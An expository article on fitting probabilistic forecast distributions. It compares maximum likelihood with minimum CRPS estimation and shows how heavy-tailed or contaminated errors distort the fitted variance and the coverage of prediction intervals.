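# Maximum likelihood, the CRPS and overstated forecast variance when the assumed distribution is wrong

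## Forecast distributions and the two scores used to fit them

A probabilistic forecast gives a full probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For example, a bell curve centred on 18°C for tomorrow's maximum temperature gives the probability of 21°C or more, or of any other range, while a point forecast gives only the 18°C. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists issue probabilistic forecasts. Forecasters usually set the width of the curve by comparing past forecasts with what happened and choosing the width that best fits the errors. Two common measures of fit are the log score, which leads to maximum likelihood, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They can give different widths on the same data, mainly when the real errors do not follow the assumed distribution.

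### Centre, width and shape

In spring 2026, 95% of one-day forecasts of maximum temperature from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, came within 2°C of the reading across about 120 sites (Met Office, 2026). Five days ahead, 77% did. If the errors follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so the one-day standard deviation is about 2/1.96, or 1.0°C. The same calculation with 77% gives about 1.7°C at five days. A forecast of 18°C for tomorrow is then a Gaussian with centre μ = 18 and scale σ = 1.0, and a forecast of 18°C for five days ahead has the same centre but σ = 1.7.

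A distribution's scale parameter sets its width. For a Gaussian, the scale is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance. N(18, 1) means a Gaussian with centre 18 and variance 1. In other families, the scale and standard deviation can differ. The logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped, has a standard deviation of about 1.8 times its scale (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018, *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*).

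Users often see the width as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, gives a two-thirds prediction interval of 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars for sea-level pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia, two days ahead. The central two thirds of a Gaussian lie within 0.97 standard deviations of the mean, so σ was about 2.4 millibars. The pressure fell inside the interval, but one outcome can't show whether the width was right. Checking the width requires the coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals over many forecasts. If 90% intervals contain 96% of outcomes, they are too wide, and the forecaster has probably overstated the variance.

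Coverage is one aspect of calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration alone is not enough to identify the better forecast, as a simulation in Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, shows. Each day, a number μ representing the state of the atmosphere is drawn from N(0, 1), and the outcome is then drawn from N(μ, 1). An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day's information and always issues N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both forecasters' 90% intervals have exactly the right coverage, but the ideal forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the climatologist's 4.7. This narrowness is called sharpness, and the paper proposes maximising it subject to calibration. Sharpness has no value without calibration, because an overconfident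 forecaster can also be sharp.

The Met Office's percentages do not determine the shape of the curve, because 95% of errors could fall within 2°C whether or not the distribution is Gaussian. Under a Gaussian with σ near 1.0°C, an error of more than 4°C should occur about once in 11,000 forecasts. With one forecast a day at 120 sites, that is roughly one such error in the whole spring. A dozen such errors would be a sign of heavy tails, meaning extreme values that are more frequent than under a Gaussian of the same variance.

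A Gaussian model fitted to heavy-tailed errors is misspecified, meaning that the true distribution lies outside the family being fitted. No values of μ and σ are correct, so the fit can only find the best Gaussian approximation, which depends on the score used to judge it.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula S(F, y) that grades a forecast distribution F against the outcome y. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe scoring rules as error measures for distributions, which do for a whole curve what squared error does for a point forecast. Lower is better throughout what follows. (Part of the literature, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, uses the opposite sign.)

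The basic requirement is that a forecaster should not be able to gain by misreporting. Let G be the true distribution of the outcome Y. A scoring rule is proper if

$$\mathrm{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathrm{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

so that on average no forecast beats the truth. It is strictly proper if only the truth reaches the minimum.

Some plausible formulas fail this test, such as minus the forecast density at the outcome, which seems to reward putting probability in the right place. If the truth is N(0, 1), forecasting that distribution scores −0.28 on average. Spreading all the probability evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 gets a better average score, −0.40, although the outcome lands outside that range 92% of the time.

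Gneiting and Raftery applied the same density score to 16,015 real forecasts of sea-level pressure. They centred a Gaussian on the mean of an ensemble, a set of runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. They set the Gaussian's standard deviation to the ensemble's standard deviation times a factor r. The ensemble was too narrow, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars and a typical spread of 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. The density score was best at r = 0.05, which gives a forecast with almost no uncertainty. The four proper scores in the comparison, including the log score and the CRPS, were all best at values of r above 1.6.

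### The log score and maximum likelihood

The log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density f at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\log f(y).$$

If the forecast is N(18, 1) and the temperature reaches 19°C, the density there is 0.242 and the score is 1.42. For a Gaussian in general, writing z = (y − μ)/σ for the standardised error,

$$\mathrm{LogS}=\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\tfrac12 z^2 .$$

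A wide forecast pays through the logarithm of σ² and a narrow one through z², which grows as σ shrinks.

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, chooses the parameters θ that give the observed data the highest joint density. For independent outcomes y₁, …, yₙ that joint density is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

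$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\prod_{i=1}^n f_\theta(y_i)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[-\log f_\theta(y_i)\bigr].$$

The expression on the right is the average log score over past data, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the average log score. This also holds when each day has its own forecast distribution, with a centre and scale that depend on that day's predictors.

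Maximum likelihood minimises the average of −log f over the data, but any proper score can be used in place of −log f. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) develops this general method. When the score is the CRPS, the method is called minimum CRPS estimation, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced for weather forecasts.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS works with the cumulative distribution function F(x), the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less. After the event that probability is no longer in doubt: it is 0 for every x below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards, which makes a step function. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two over all values of x:

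$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx .$$

One can read this as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts. Will it stay at or below 15°C? At or below 15.1°C? For each threshold the squared gap is the Brier score, the usual grade for a probability of a yes-or-no event, and the integral totals the grades. If the forecast has a finite mean, there is an equivalent form:

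$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathrm E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm E|X-X'|,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The quantity E|X − y| is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. Used alone, it would push a forecaster to pile all the probability on the median, because any spread adds distance. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws gives back just enough credit for spread to make the score proper.

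Both terms are distances, so the CRPS is in the units of the data. For a point forecast, X always equals the forecast value, so the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. On the day that reaches 19°C, a point forecast of 18°C scores 1°C and N(18, 1) scores 0.60°C. The log score is not in the units of the data. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8 but adds 0.59 to every log score, so only differences in log score between forecasts are meaningful.

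The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, whereas the CRPS takes distance into account, so placing probability close to the outcome improves the score even if it isn't exactly at the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the CRPS the most popular score for real-valued variables in meteorology and give its sensitivity to distance as one of the reasons. The CRPS also doesn't need a density, so a forecaster can apply it directly to an ensemble of model runs.

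For a Gaussian forecast the integral has a closed form,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\Bigl\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Bigr\},$$

with φ and Φ the density and cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1).

In the simulation with the two calibrated forecasters, the sharper one, the ideal forecaster, does better on both scores. It averages 1.42 on the log score and 0.56 on the CRPS, while the climatologist averages 1.77 and 0.80.

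### One forecast, three outcomes

The two scores differ in a way that matters for fitting when an outcome lands far from the centre of the forecast. Here are both scores for the forecast N(0, 1) when the outcome is zero, two and six standard deviations from the centre.

| Outcome | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 18.92 | 5.44 |

The columns have different units, so the useful comparison is how fast each one grows. Between outcomes 2 and 6, the log score rises by 16 and the CRPS by about 4. Between 6 and 10, the log score rises by another 32 and the CRPS by another 4. The log score grows quadratically because it contains ½z². In the CRPS, 2Φ(z) − 1 is practically 1 once z is large, so the score becomes the distance from the centre to the outcome minus 0.56, which grows linearly. Gneiting and colleagues emphasise this difference in growth and prefer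 the CRPS because the log score is so sensitive to outliers.

The log score grows quadratically with the distance between the observation and the forecast mean when the forecast is Gaussian, because minus the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a parabola. A density with heavier tails falls off more slowly, so the log score also rises more slowly. A forecaster who worries about outliers can therefore change the assumed distribution instead of the score.

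### What propriety guarantees

Both scores are strictly proper, the log score for distributions with densities and the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean, so propriety does not explain why the CRPS penalizes outliers less heavily. Propriety concerns the average score when outcomes come from a given true distribution, and it does not limit how much one extreme outcome can change a fit. Dawid and colleagues treat robustness as a separate property, which holds when a single observation can move the estimate only by a bounded amount, and they work out which proper scores have it.

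If the true distribution belongs to the assumed family, its parameters minimise the expected score under any strictly proper rule. As the amount of data grows, the average score approaches the expected score and, under mild technical conditions, the estimate approaches the true parameters. A forecaster whose errors are Gaussian will therefore get the same μ and σ from maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation, apart from sampling noise, which is somewhat smaller for maximum likelihood. Gebetsberger and colleagues use a difference between the two fits as a sign that the regression model is probably misspecified.

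When the assumed family does not contain the true distribution, neither fit can recover it. Each fit instead tends toward the member of the family closest to the truth, with closeness defined by the score. The log score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the forecast density. The CRPS uses the integrated squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions.

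The two scores can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently, even when only the variances are wrong. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares two forecasts of a Gaussian truth, one with twice the true variance and one with half. If the truth is N(0, 1), the wide forecast has the lower (better) expected log score, 1.52 against 1.57, but the narrow forecast has a slightly lower expected CRPS, 0.578 against 0.584. The true distribution has better expected scores than either forecast, with a log score of 1.42 and a CRPS of 0.564.

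## How maximum likelihood sets the spread, and what an outlier does to it

If a Gaussian forecast has the same variance every day, maximum likelihood sets that variance to the average squared error over past data. An error of 6 therefore counts 36 times as much as an error of 1, and a few large errors can mostly determine the width of every forecast.

### The condition for σ

Take n past forecasts with centres μᵢ and a common scale σ. Their average log score is

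$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\log\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\mu_i)^2 .$$

The derivative with respect to σ is

$$\frac1\sigma\Bigl(1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2\Bigr),$$

which is zero when the average of z² is exactly 1. The derivative is negative for smaller σ and positive for larger σ, so this is the only minimum. In terms of the errors themselves, the fitted variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\mu_i)^2 .$$

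An outcome z standard deviations from the centre adds 1 − z² to the balance. Outcomes within one standard deviation lower the estimate of σ, but each adds at most 1. An outcome at z = 2 adds −3, and one at z = 6 adds −35, so it takes 35 outcomes exactly at the centre to offset one at z = 6.

Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2024) explain this sensitivity more generally in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the fitted model has to put enough probability wherever the data fall, including at outliers. A Gaussian with a fixed centre can only do that by widening. Raising σ from 1 to 1.16 multiplies the density at 6 by about 90 and lowers the density at the centre by only 14%.

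### One large error among a hundred

The influence function measures how far one added observation moves an estimate, depending on where the observation lies. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, defines it by moving a small share ε of the distribution to a single point y and taking the rate at which the estimate changes as ε shrinks to zero. For a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood this takes one line. The variance becomes (1 − ε)σ² + ε(y − μ)², which changes at the rate σ²(z² − 1), and so σ changes at the rate

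$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\frac{\sigma\,(z^2-1)}{2}.$$

The influence is lowest, at −σ/2, for an outcome exactly at the centre, and it has no upper limit. Broniatowski and Vajda (2009), in *Several Applications of Divergence Criteria in Continuous Families*, study a family of estimators for a Gaussian's scale that has maximum likelihood as its limiting case. Their formula reduces to this one in the limit, and the influence is bounded for every other estimator in the family.

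Dividing the influence function by n gives the approximate effect of one observation in a sample of n. Suppose that 99 errors have an average square of 1 and the hundredth error is 6. The approximate rise in σ is 35/200, or 17.5%. The exact variance is (99 + 36)/100 = 1.35, so σ is 1.16 and the exact rise is 16%. The approximation is a little high because it is linear. Around 1970, John Tukey proposed an exact version for samples called the "sensitivity curve", as Huber (2002) recounts in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. It adds an observation to the data, recomputes the estimate and multiplies the change by n. Here it gives 16.2, compared with 17.5 from the influence function.

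If the other errors are Gaussian, a nominal 90% interval with the new σ covers 94% of outcomes whose errors follow that same distribution. A hundredth error of 10 would raise σ by 41%, and one of 20 would more than double it. A misplaced decimal point could easily produce either error.

A single outlier has less effect on σ in a longer record. Among 1,000 errors, one at z = 6 raises σ by only 1.7%. But if large errors occur at a steady rate, a longer record also contains more of them, so σ settles at a higher value than it would without them.

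### The contaminated-normal example

A standard model of that situation is the contaminated normal distribution, in which most errors come from one Gaussian and a small share come from a much wider one. Simon Newcomb had used mixtures of Gaussians to describe measurement errors by 1886. According to Huber, Tukey was apparently the first to recognise, in 1960, how badly some standard methods perform when contamination is barely detectable.

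In the example used from here on, 95% of errors come from N(0, 1) and 5% from N(0, 25), a Gaussian with standard deviation 5. This is wider than the contamination Tukey considered, which had three times the standard deviation of the main Gaussian and made up at most about 10% of the data. With a large sample, maximum likelihood gives the Gaussian forecast a centre of 0 and a variance of

$$0.95\times1+0.05\times25=2.2,$$

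so σ = 1.48. The wide component supplies 5% of the errors and 57% of the variance.

The table compares the intervals from this fit with the intervals that would have the stated coverage.

| Stated coverage | Fitted interval | Correct interval | Actual coverage of fitted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.00 | ±0.71 | 65.7% |
| 90% | ±2.44 | ±1.83 | 95.5% |
| 95% | ±2.91 | ±2.35 | 96.8% |
| 99% | ±3.82 | ±6.41 | 97.8% |

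The "50%" interval is about 40% too wide and contains about 66% of outcomes. The excess width shrinks as the stated coverage rises, until at a little over 97% the fitted interval is, by coincidence, the right width. Beyond that it is too narrow, and more than twice as many outcomes fall outside the 99% interval as should.

These figures are for large samples. In a short record, σ also depends heavily on chance. A sample of 100 errors contains five from the wide component on average, but two or eight would not be surprising. The expected squared error corresponds to a σ of about 1.2 if there are two such errors and about 1.7 if there are eight.

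Very little contamination is enough to cause the instability. Hampel recalls a dispute from around 1920 between the statistician Ronald Fisher and the astronomer Arthur Eddington over whether to measure spread by squared or absolute errors. Fisher pointed out that squared errors give the more precise estimate when the data are exactly Gaussian. In Tukey's model, contamination of only 0.18% is enough to make absolute errors more precise.

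### Three standards for "overstated"

Gneiting and colleagues give the rule of thumb that forecasts fitted by maximum likelihood tend to be too spread out, with unnecessarily wide intervals and too much coverage. *Scoring rule nets* (Roordink and Hess) states that outliers can increase the forecast variance disproportionately when the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. Whether the variance of 2.2 in the contaminated-normal example is overstated depends on what one compares it with.

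One comparison is with the variance of the uncontaminated errors, which is 1. The fitted variance is more than twice that. This comparison makes sense if the wide component consists of faulty readings and the forecaster wants to describe the process behind the sound ones. The standard is demanding, and many estimators built to resist outliers also fail it. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) shows that two standard robust measures of scale, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation, do not converge to the uncontaminated scale when a fixed share of the data is contaminated. In the example, even with unlimited data, both would give a σ of 1.05 after the usual conversion for a Gaussian, which is still much closer to 1 than the fitted 1.48.

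For a forecaster who issues intervals, the right σ depends on the interval. It is 1.05 for the 50% interval and 1.11 for the 90% interval, so the fitted σ of 1.48 makes both too wide. The 99% interval needs a σ of 2.49, so the fitted value makes it too narrow. No single σ makes every interval right, because the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. The rule of thumb that the fit is too wide therefore applies only to the middle of the distribution.

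The Gaussian fit gives the correct total variance of the errors, 2.2. The derivation of the condition for σ did not use the true distribution. The fitted variance is the average squared error, which approaches the true mean squared error as the sample grows, provided that is finite. If the forecaster also estimates the centre from the same n errors, the fitted variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance, which is slightly too low.

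The total variance matters when errors are added up. Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand in 100 towns, with independent errors that follow the contaminated-normal example. The standard deviation of the summed error is 10 × 1.48 = 14.8, and the sum is close to Gaussian even though the individual errors are not. If the company used σ = 1.05 because it gives good 50% intervals for single towns, its 90% intervals for total demand would cover only about three quarters of outcomes.

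Econometricians rely on the same property in GARCH models, which forecast the variance of a financial return from past squared returns and past variances. Real returns have heavy tails, but fitting with a Gaussian likelihood still recovers the right level of variance in large samples. Qi, Xiu and Fan (2010), in *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models*, express this with a factor η, the ratio of the fitted scale to the true standard deviation. The factor is 1 if the assumed density is Gaussian or is the true one, and generally differs from 1 otherwise.

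### A family that gets the total variance wrong

The Gaussian fit gets the total variance right because the Gaussian log density contains the square of the error. Replace the square by a fourth power and the result changes. Consider the family with density proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(-(|y|/\alpha)^4\bigr),$$

which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian. Its log score is log α + (|y|/α)⁴ plus a constant. Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives α⁴ = 4 E[Y⁴], so maximum likelihood matches the fourth moment of the data and leaves the variance to follow from the assumed shape.

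Suppose the data are standard Gaussian, with variance 1 and E[Y⁴] = 3. Then α⁴ = 12 and α² = 3.46. A member of this family has variance α²Γ(3/4)/Γ(1/4), where Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(3/4)/Γ(1/4) = 0.338. The fitted variance is therefore 3.46 × 0.338 = 1.17, which is 17% too high. This happens because the data have heavier tails than the assumed distribution, even though they contain no outliers in any ordinary sense.

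For any data centred on zero, the fitted variance divided by the true variance is √(κ/2.19), where κ is the data's kurtosis (the average fourth power of the error divided by the squared variance) and 2.19 is the family's kurtosis. A Gaussian has κ = 3. Qi and colleagues cite a kurtosis of 4.6 for the standardised errors of a GARCH model fitted to monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index, for which the family would overstate the variance by 45%. In the contaminated-normal example, κ is about 20 and the fitted variance is 6.6 instead of 2.2. A single outlier also affects this fit more than the Gaussian fit, because its influence grows with the fourth power of its distance. One error of 6 among 100 otherwise Gaussian errors raises the scale by 52%, compared with 16% for the Gaussian fit.

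A wrong shape can also make the variance too low. The Laplace density, proportional to exp(−|y|/b), has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Maximum likelihood sets b to the average absolute error, and the variance is 2b². This variance is 1.27 on Gaussian data, which is 27% too high, and 1.83 on the contaminated-normal errors, which is 17% too low. So a forecaster who switches to a heavier-tailed family to limit the effect of outliers may no longer get the total variance right. Qi and colleagues deal with this by first fitting a Gaussian, using its residuals to estimate η, and then correcting the non-Gaussian fit by that factor.

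### When the scale varies from case to case

Few working forecasts use one σ for every day. In nonhomogeneous regression, both the centre and the scale depend on predictors. In the weather version, also called EMOS (ensemble model output statistics), the main predictor of the scale is the spread of the ensemble. Gneiting and colleagues set the variance to c + dS², where S² is the ensemble variance, while Gebetsberger and colleagues work with logarithms:

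$$\log\sigma_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1x_i,\qquad x_i=\log(\text{ensemble standard deviation}).$$

For this equation, maximum likelihood imposes two conditions:

$$\sum_i(z_i^2-1)=0,\qquad \sum_i x_i\,(z_i^2-1)=0 .$$

The average of z² is again 1, and z² must also be uncorrelated with the predictor x. An outlier contributes x(z² − 1) to the condition for the slope γ₁, so its effect depends on both its size and how unusual the predictor was that day. Hampel describes the same multiplication of residual and position for an ordinary regression line, using the example of one ancient astronomical observation among modern ones. Limiting the effect of large residuals is not enough in such a case, because the point's position also has an influence.

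As an example of the tilt, take 100 past days, with x coded as −1 on 25 days of low ensemble spread, 0 on 50 middling days and 1 on 25 days of high spread. Suppose the scale equation starts out correct, with an average z² of 1 in each group. Now change one error on a high-spread day to z = 6, keeping the average z² of the other 24 at 1. Solving the two conditions again multiplies σ by 1.41 on high-spread days, by 1.13 on middling days and by 0.91 on low-spread days. If outcomes are otherwise Gaussian, nominal 90% intervals will cover 98% of them on high-spread days and 86% on low-spread days, even though no errors on low-spread days changed. If the same outlier had fallen on a middling day, σ would have risen by 16% on all days.

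The effect is larger when the unusual cases are rare. With 90 calm days and 10 stormy ones, and a scale equation that fits one σ to each group, a single error at z = 6 on a stormy day multiplies the stormy-day σ by 2.1 and leaves the calm-day σ unchanged. Every later storm then gets a forecast about twice as wide as it should be.

Roordink and Hess say that the inflated variance is a problem for models whose scale varies, but not necessarily for models with a constant error distribution. However, the constant-scale model's intervals can also be badly wrong, as the contaminated-normal example shows. The constant-scale model is easier to correct, because a forecaster can multiply σ by one number, at least for a chosen interval, while no single multiplier will correct a scale equation with the wrong slope.

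Heavy tails do not consistently raise or lower the equation's slope if outliers are equally likely at every predictor value. Gebetsberger and colleagues simulated observations from logistic distributions, which have somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, with a true intercept γ₀ of 0.9 and a true slope γ₁ of 1.3. They fitted Gaussian models to 1,000 datasets of 5,000 cases each. The median slope was correct, but the intercept was above 0.9, and higher under maximum likelihood than under minimum CRPS estimation.

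Most of that gap arises because a logistic distribution's standard deviation is about 1.8 times its scale. The logarithm of 1.8 is about 0.6, so a Gaussian with the correct total variance should have an intercept of about 1.5. An intercept well above 0.9 is therefore not evidence that maximum likelihood overstated the total variance. The Gaussian forecasts were still too wide in the middle, where too many of the simulated outcomes fell.

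### Errors to resist and events to forecast

The figures for the contaminated-normal example are the same whether the wide component represents broken thermometers or real storms, but the word "overstate" applies differently in the two cases.

Hampel collected estimates of the share of gross errors, such as misread instruments and copying mistakes: about 10% in engineering data, 8 to 12% in a spot check of a clinic's medical records, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected in seismogram readings. He concluded that data typically contain 5 to 10% wrong values. Those figures are more than fifty years old, and a modern automated record may be much cleaner or may fail in other ways. If the large errors come from mistakes like these, a forecast of the actual temperature should aim for the uncontaminated variance. A σ of 1.48 then overstates the spread, because such mistakes do not affect the temperature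 itself.

However, clean data can also have heavy tails. Hampel notes that large, high-quality samples in astronomy and geodesy have tails that are mildly but definitely longer than a Gaussian's. A front that arrives six hours early can produce a large temperature error even when every instrument is working. Such errors will happen again, so the forecast should allow for them.

Suppose the wide component is real. An error larger than 5 then occurs about once in 63 forecasts. The maximum likelihood Gaussian, with σ = 1.48, puts it at about once in 1,300, so it seriously understates the risk even though many would call its variance overstated. A Gaussian with the uncontaminated σ of 1 is far worse, at about once in 1.7 million. Reducing the influence of outliers on σ therefore makes this forecast more accurate in the middle but less accurate in the tails.

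Hampel argued for robust methods but accepted that they do not suit every problem. His example was estimating average income, where a few very large incomes are a real part of the answer and the analyst has to attend to the tail directly. Someone setting flood defences likewise cannot discount the largest floods. A forecaster who wants a good 50% interval for tomorrow's temperature, however, loses little by limiting the weight of extreme values.

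The scores cannot determine which case applies because they use only the numbers, not information about how each number arose. To find out, a forecaster has to check each large error in the station log or the weather charts. Huber reports that Tukey advised routinely using classical and robust methods side by side, and thinking hard when their results differ enough to matter.

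## Fitting the same forecast by the continuous ranked probability score

Minimum CRPS estimation keeps the Gaussian forecast and changes only the score that the forecaster minimises. In the contaminated-normal example, this lowers σ from 1.48 to 1.08. The intervals become more accurate in the middle and less accurate in the far tails, and the forecast variance no longer matches the total variance of the errors.

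### The conditions for the centre and σ

The CRPS of a Gaussian forecast is σ times a function of the standardised error z = (y − μ)/σ:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\,g(z),\qquad g(z)=z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The derivative of Φ(z) is φ(z), and the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so two terms cancel:

$$g'(z)=[2\Phi(z)-1]+2z\varphi(z)-2z\varphi(z)=2\Phi(z)-1 .$$

Since z changes at the rate −1/σ with μ and −z/σ with σ, the derivatives of the score are

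$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\mu}=1-2\Phi(z),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=g(z)-z\,g'(z)=2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}.$$

If all the forecasts share one σ and one correction to the centre, the best fit sets the average of each derivative to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[2\Phi(z_i)-1\bigr]=0,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(z_i)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi}\approx0.282 .$$

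Minimising the CRPS over the centre of the normal forecast requires Φ(z), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, to average one half, where z is the error divided by the forecast standard deviation. Maximum likelihood requires z to average zero, which makes the centre a mean. Under the CRPS, the quantity that must average zero is 2Φ(z) − 1. It is nearly proportional to z for small errors but levels off at ±1, so large errors affect the centre only through their sign, as they do for a median.

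Multiplying both sides of the condition for σ by √(2π) makes it easier to compare with maximum likelihood. The average of exp(−z²/2) must then equal 1/√2, or 0.707, whereas maximum likelihood requires the average of z² to equal 1. The value of exp(−z²/2) is 1 when the error is zero and close to 0 when the error is very large. Errors smaller than 0.83σ lower the estimate of σ and larger ones raise it, compared with a threshold of 1σ under maximum likelihood.

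Dawid and colleagues prove that, for any proper score, conditions of this kind hold on average at the true parameters if the model is correct. Gaussian errors satisfy the conditions here, because 2Φ(z) − 1 is then uniform between −1 and 1, so it averages zero, and exp(−z²/2) averages exactly 1/√2.

### How far one error can move the fit

An observation's influence on σ is minus its derivative of the score, divided by the average second derivative. For Gaussian errors the average second derivative with respect to σ is 1/(2√π σ), which gives

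$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\sigma\,\bigl(2-4\sqrt\pi\,\varphi(z)\bigr).$$

This never exceeds 2σ. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the general rule that the influence is bounded if and only if the derivative of the score is bounded as the outcome varies. The derivative of the CRPS with respect to σ lies between −0.56 and 0.23. The corresponding derivative of the Gaussian log score contains z² and has no lower limit.

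| Standardised error | Influence on σ, maximum likelihood | Influence on σ, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50σ | −0.83σ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.28σ |
| 1.5 | 0.63σ | 1.08σ |
| 2 | 1.50σ | 1.62σ |
| 3 | 4.00σ | 1.97σ |
| 6 | 17.50σ | 2.00σ |
| 10 | 49.50σ | 2.00σ |

An error between about 0.65 and 2.1 standard deviations raises σ more (or lowers it less) under the CRPS than under maximum likelihood. Larger errors raise σ less under the CRPS, and this advantage is large from 3 standard deviations onwards.

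When one error of 6 is added to 99 errors spread like a standard Gaussian, the CRPS estimate of σ rises by 2.1%, compared with 16% for maximum likelihood. A nominal 90% interval then covers 90.7% of ordinary outcomes under the CRPS and 94% under maximum likelihood. If the added error is 20, the CRPS estimate still rises by 2.1%, while the maximum likelihood estimate more than doubles. The CRPS also limits the influence of a single error on the estimated centre, to √π σ, or 1.77σ, so one error of 6 among 100 moves the centre by about 0.02, compared with 0.06 under maximum likelihood.

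Outliers still affect the CRPS fit, however. An error of 6 and an error of 600 both raise σ by the maximum amount, and many such errors can raise it considerably. *Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (Livieri and Palmari, 2026) calls this behaviour "tail-saturating", in contrast to "redescending" scores, under which an outlier's effect shrinks to zero as the error grows.

Livieri and Palmari study models that revise the forecast variance after every observation, as in finance. In the simplest version, each observation changes the log variance by −a times the derivative of the score, where a is a constant. With the Gaussian log score, the change is a(z² − 1). An observation at z = 10 raises the log variance by 99a, and no later observation can lower it by more than a, so recovery takes at least 99 observations unless the model also pulls the variance back towards a long-run level. With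 the CRPS, the same outlier raises the log variance by 0.56a and an observation at the centre lowers it by up to 0.23a, so recovery can take as few as three observations.

The limit does not require a Gaussian forecast. For any location-scale family with a finite mean, the CRPS of a distant outcome is its distance from the centre minus a constant multiple of σ, so widening the forecast improves the score at a fixed rate, however distant the outcome is.

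### The contaminated-normal example

When errors come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of exp(−y²/2σ²) is σ/√(σ² + s²). In the example, 95% of errors have s = 1 and 5% have s = 5, and the centre is 0 by symmetry. The condition for σ becomes

$$0.95\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}+0.05\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+25}}=\frac1{\sqrt2},$$

which gives σ = 1.08. This is close to the 1.05 from the interquartile range or the median absolute deviation.

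| Stated coverage | Actual coverage, maximum likelihood (σ = 1.48) | Actual coverage, CRPS (σ = 1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.7% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| 95% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

The CRPS fit is far better than maximum likelihood for the 50% interval and nearly exact for the 90% interval. At 95% the two fits miss by similar amounts in opposite directions. At 99% both intervals are too narrow, with 3.4% of outcomes falling outside the CRPS interval and 2.2% outside the maximum likelihood interval. When Gebetsberger and colleagues fitted Gaussian forecasts to simulated logistic errors, the CRPS forecasts were also better calibrated in the middle, but more outcomes fell in their extreme tails.

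The difference is greater for larger errors. The CRPS forecast gives an error larger than 5 a probability of about 1 in 280,000, compared with 1 in 1,300 for the maximum likelihood forecast and a true rate of 1 in 63. Neither forecast would be useful to someone planning for such errors.

Making the wide component wider hardly changes the CRPS fit. If its standard deviation is 50 instead of 5, the CRPS estimate of σ rises only to 1.11, whereas maximum likelihood gives 11.2. But if more than about 29% of errors (exactly 1 − 1/√2) are extreme, the CRPS estimate can also grow without limit.

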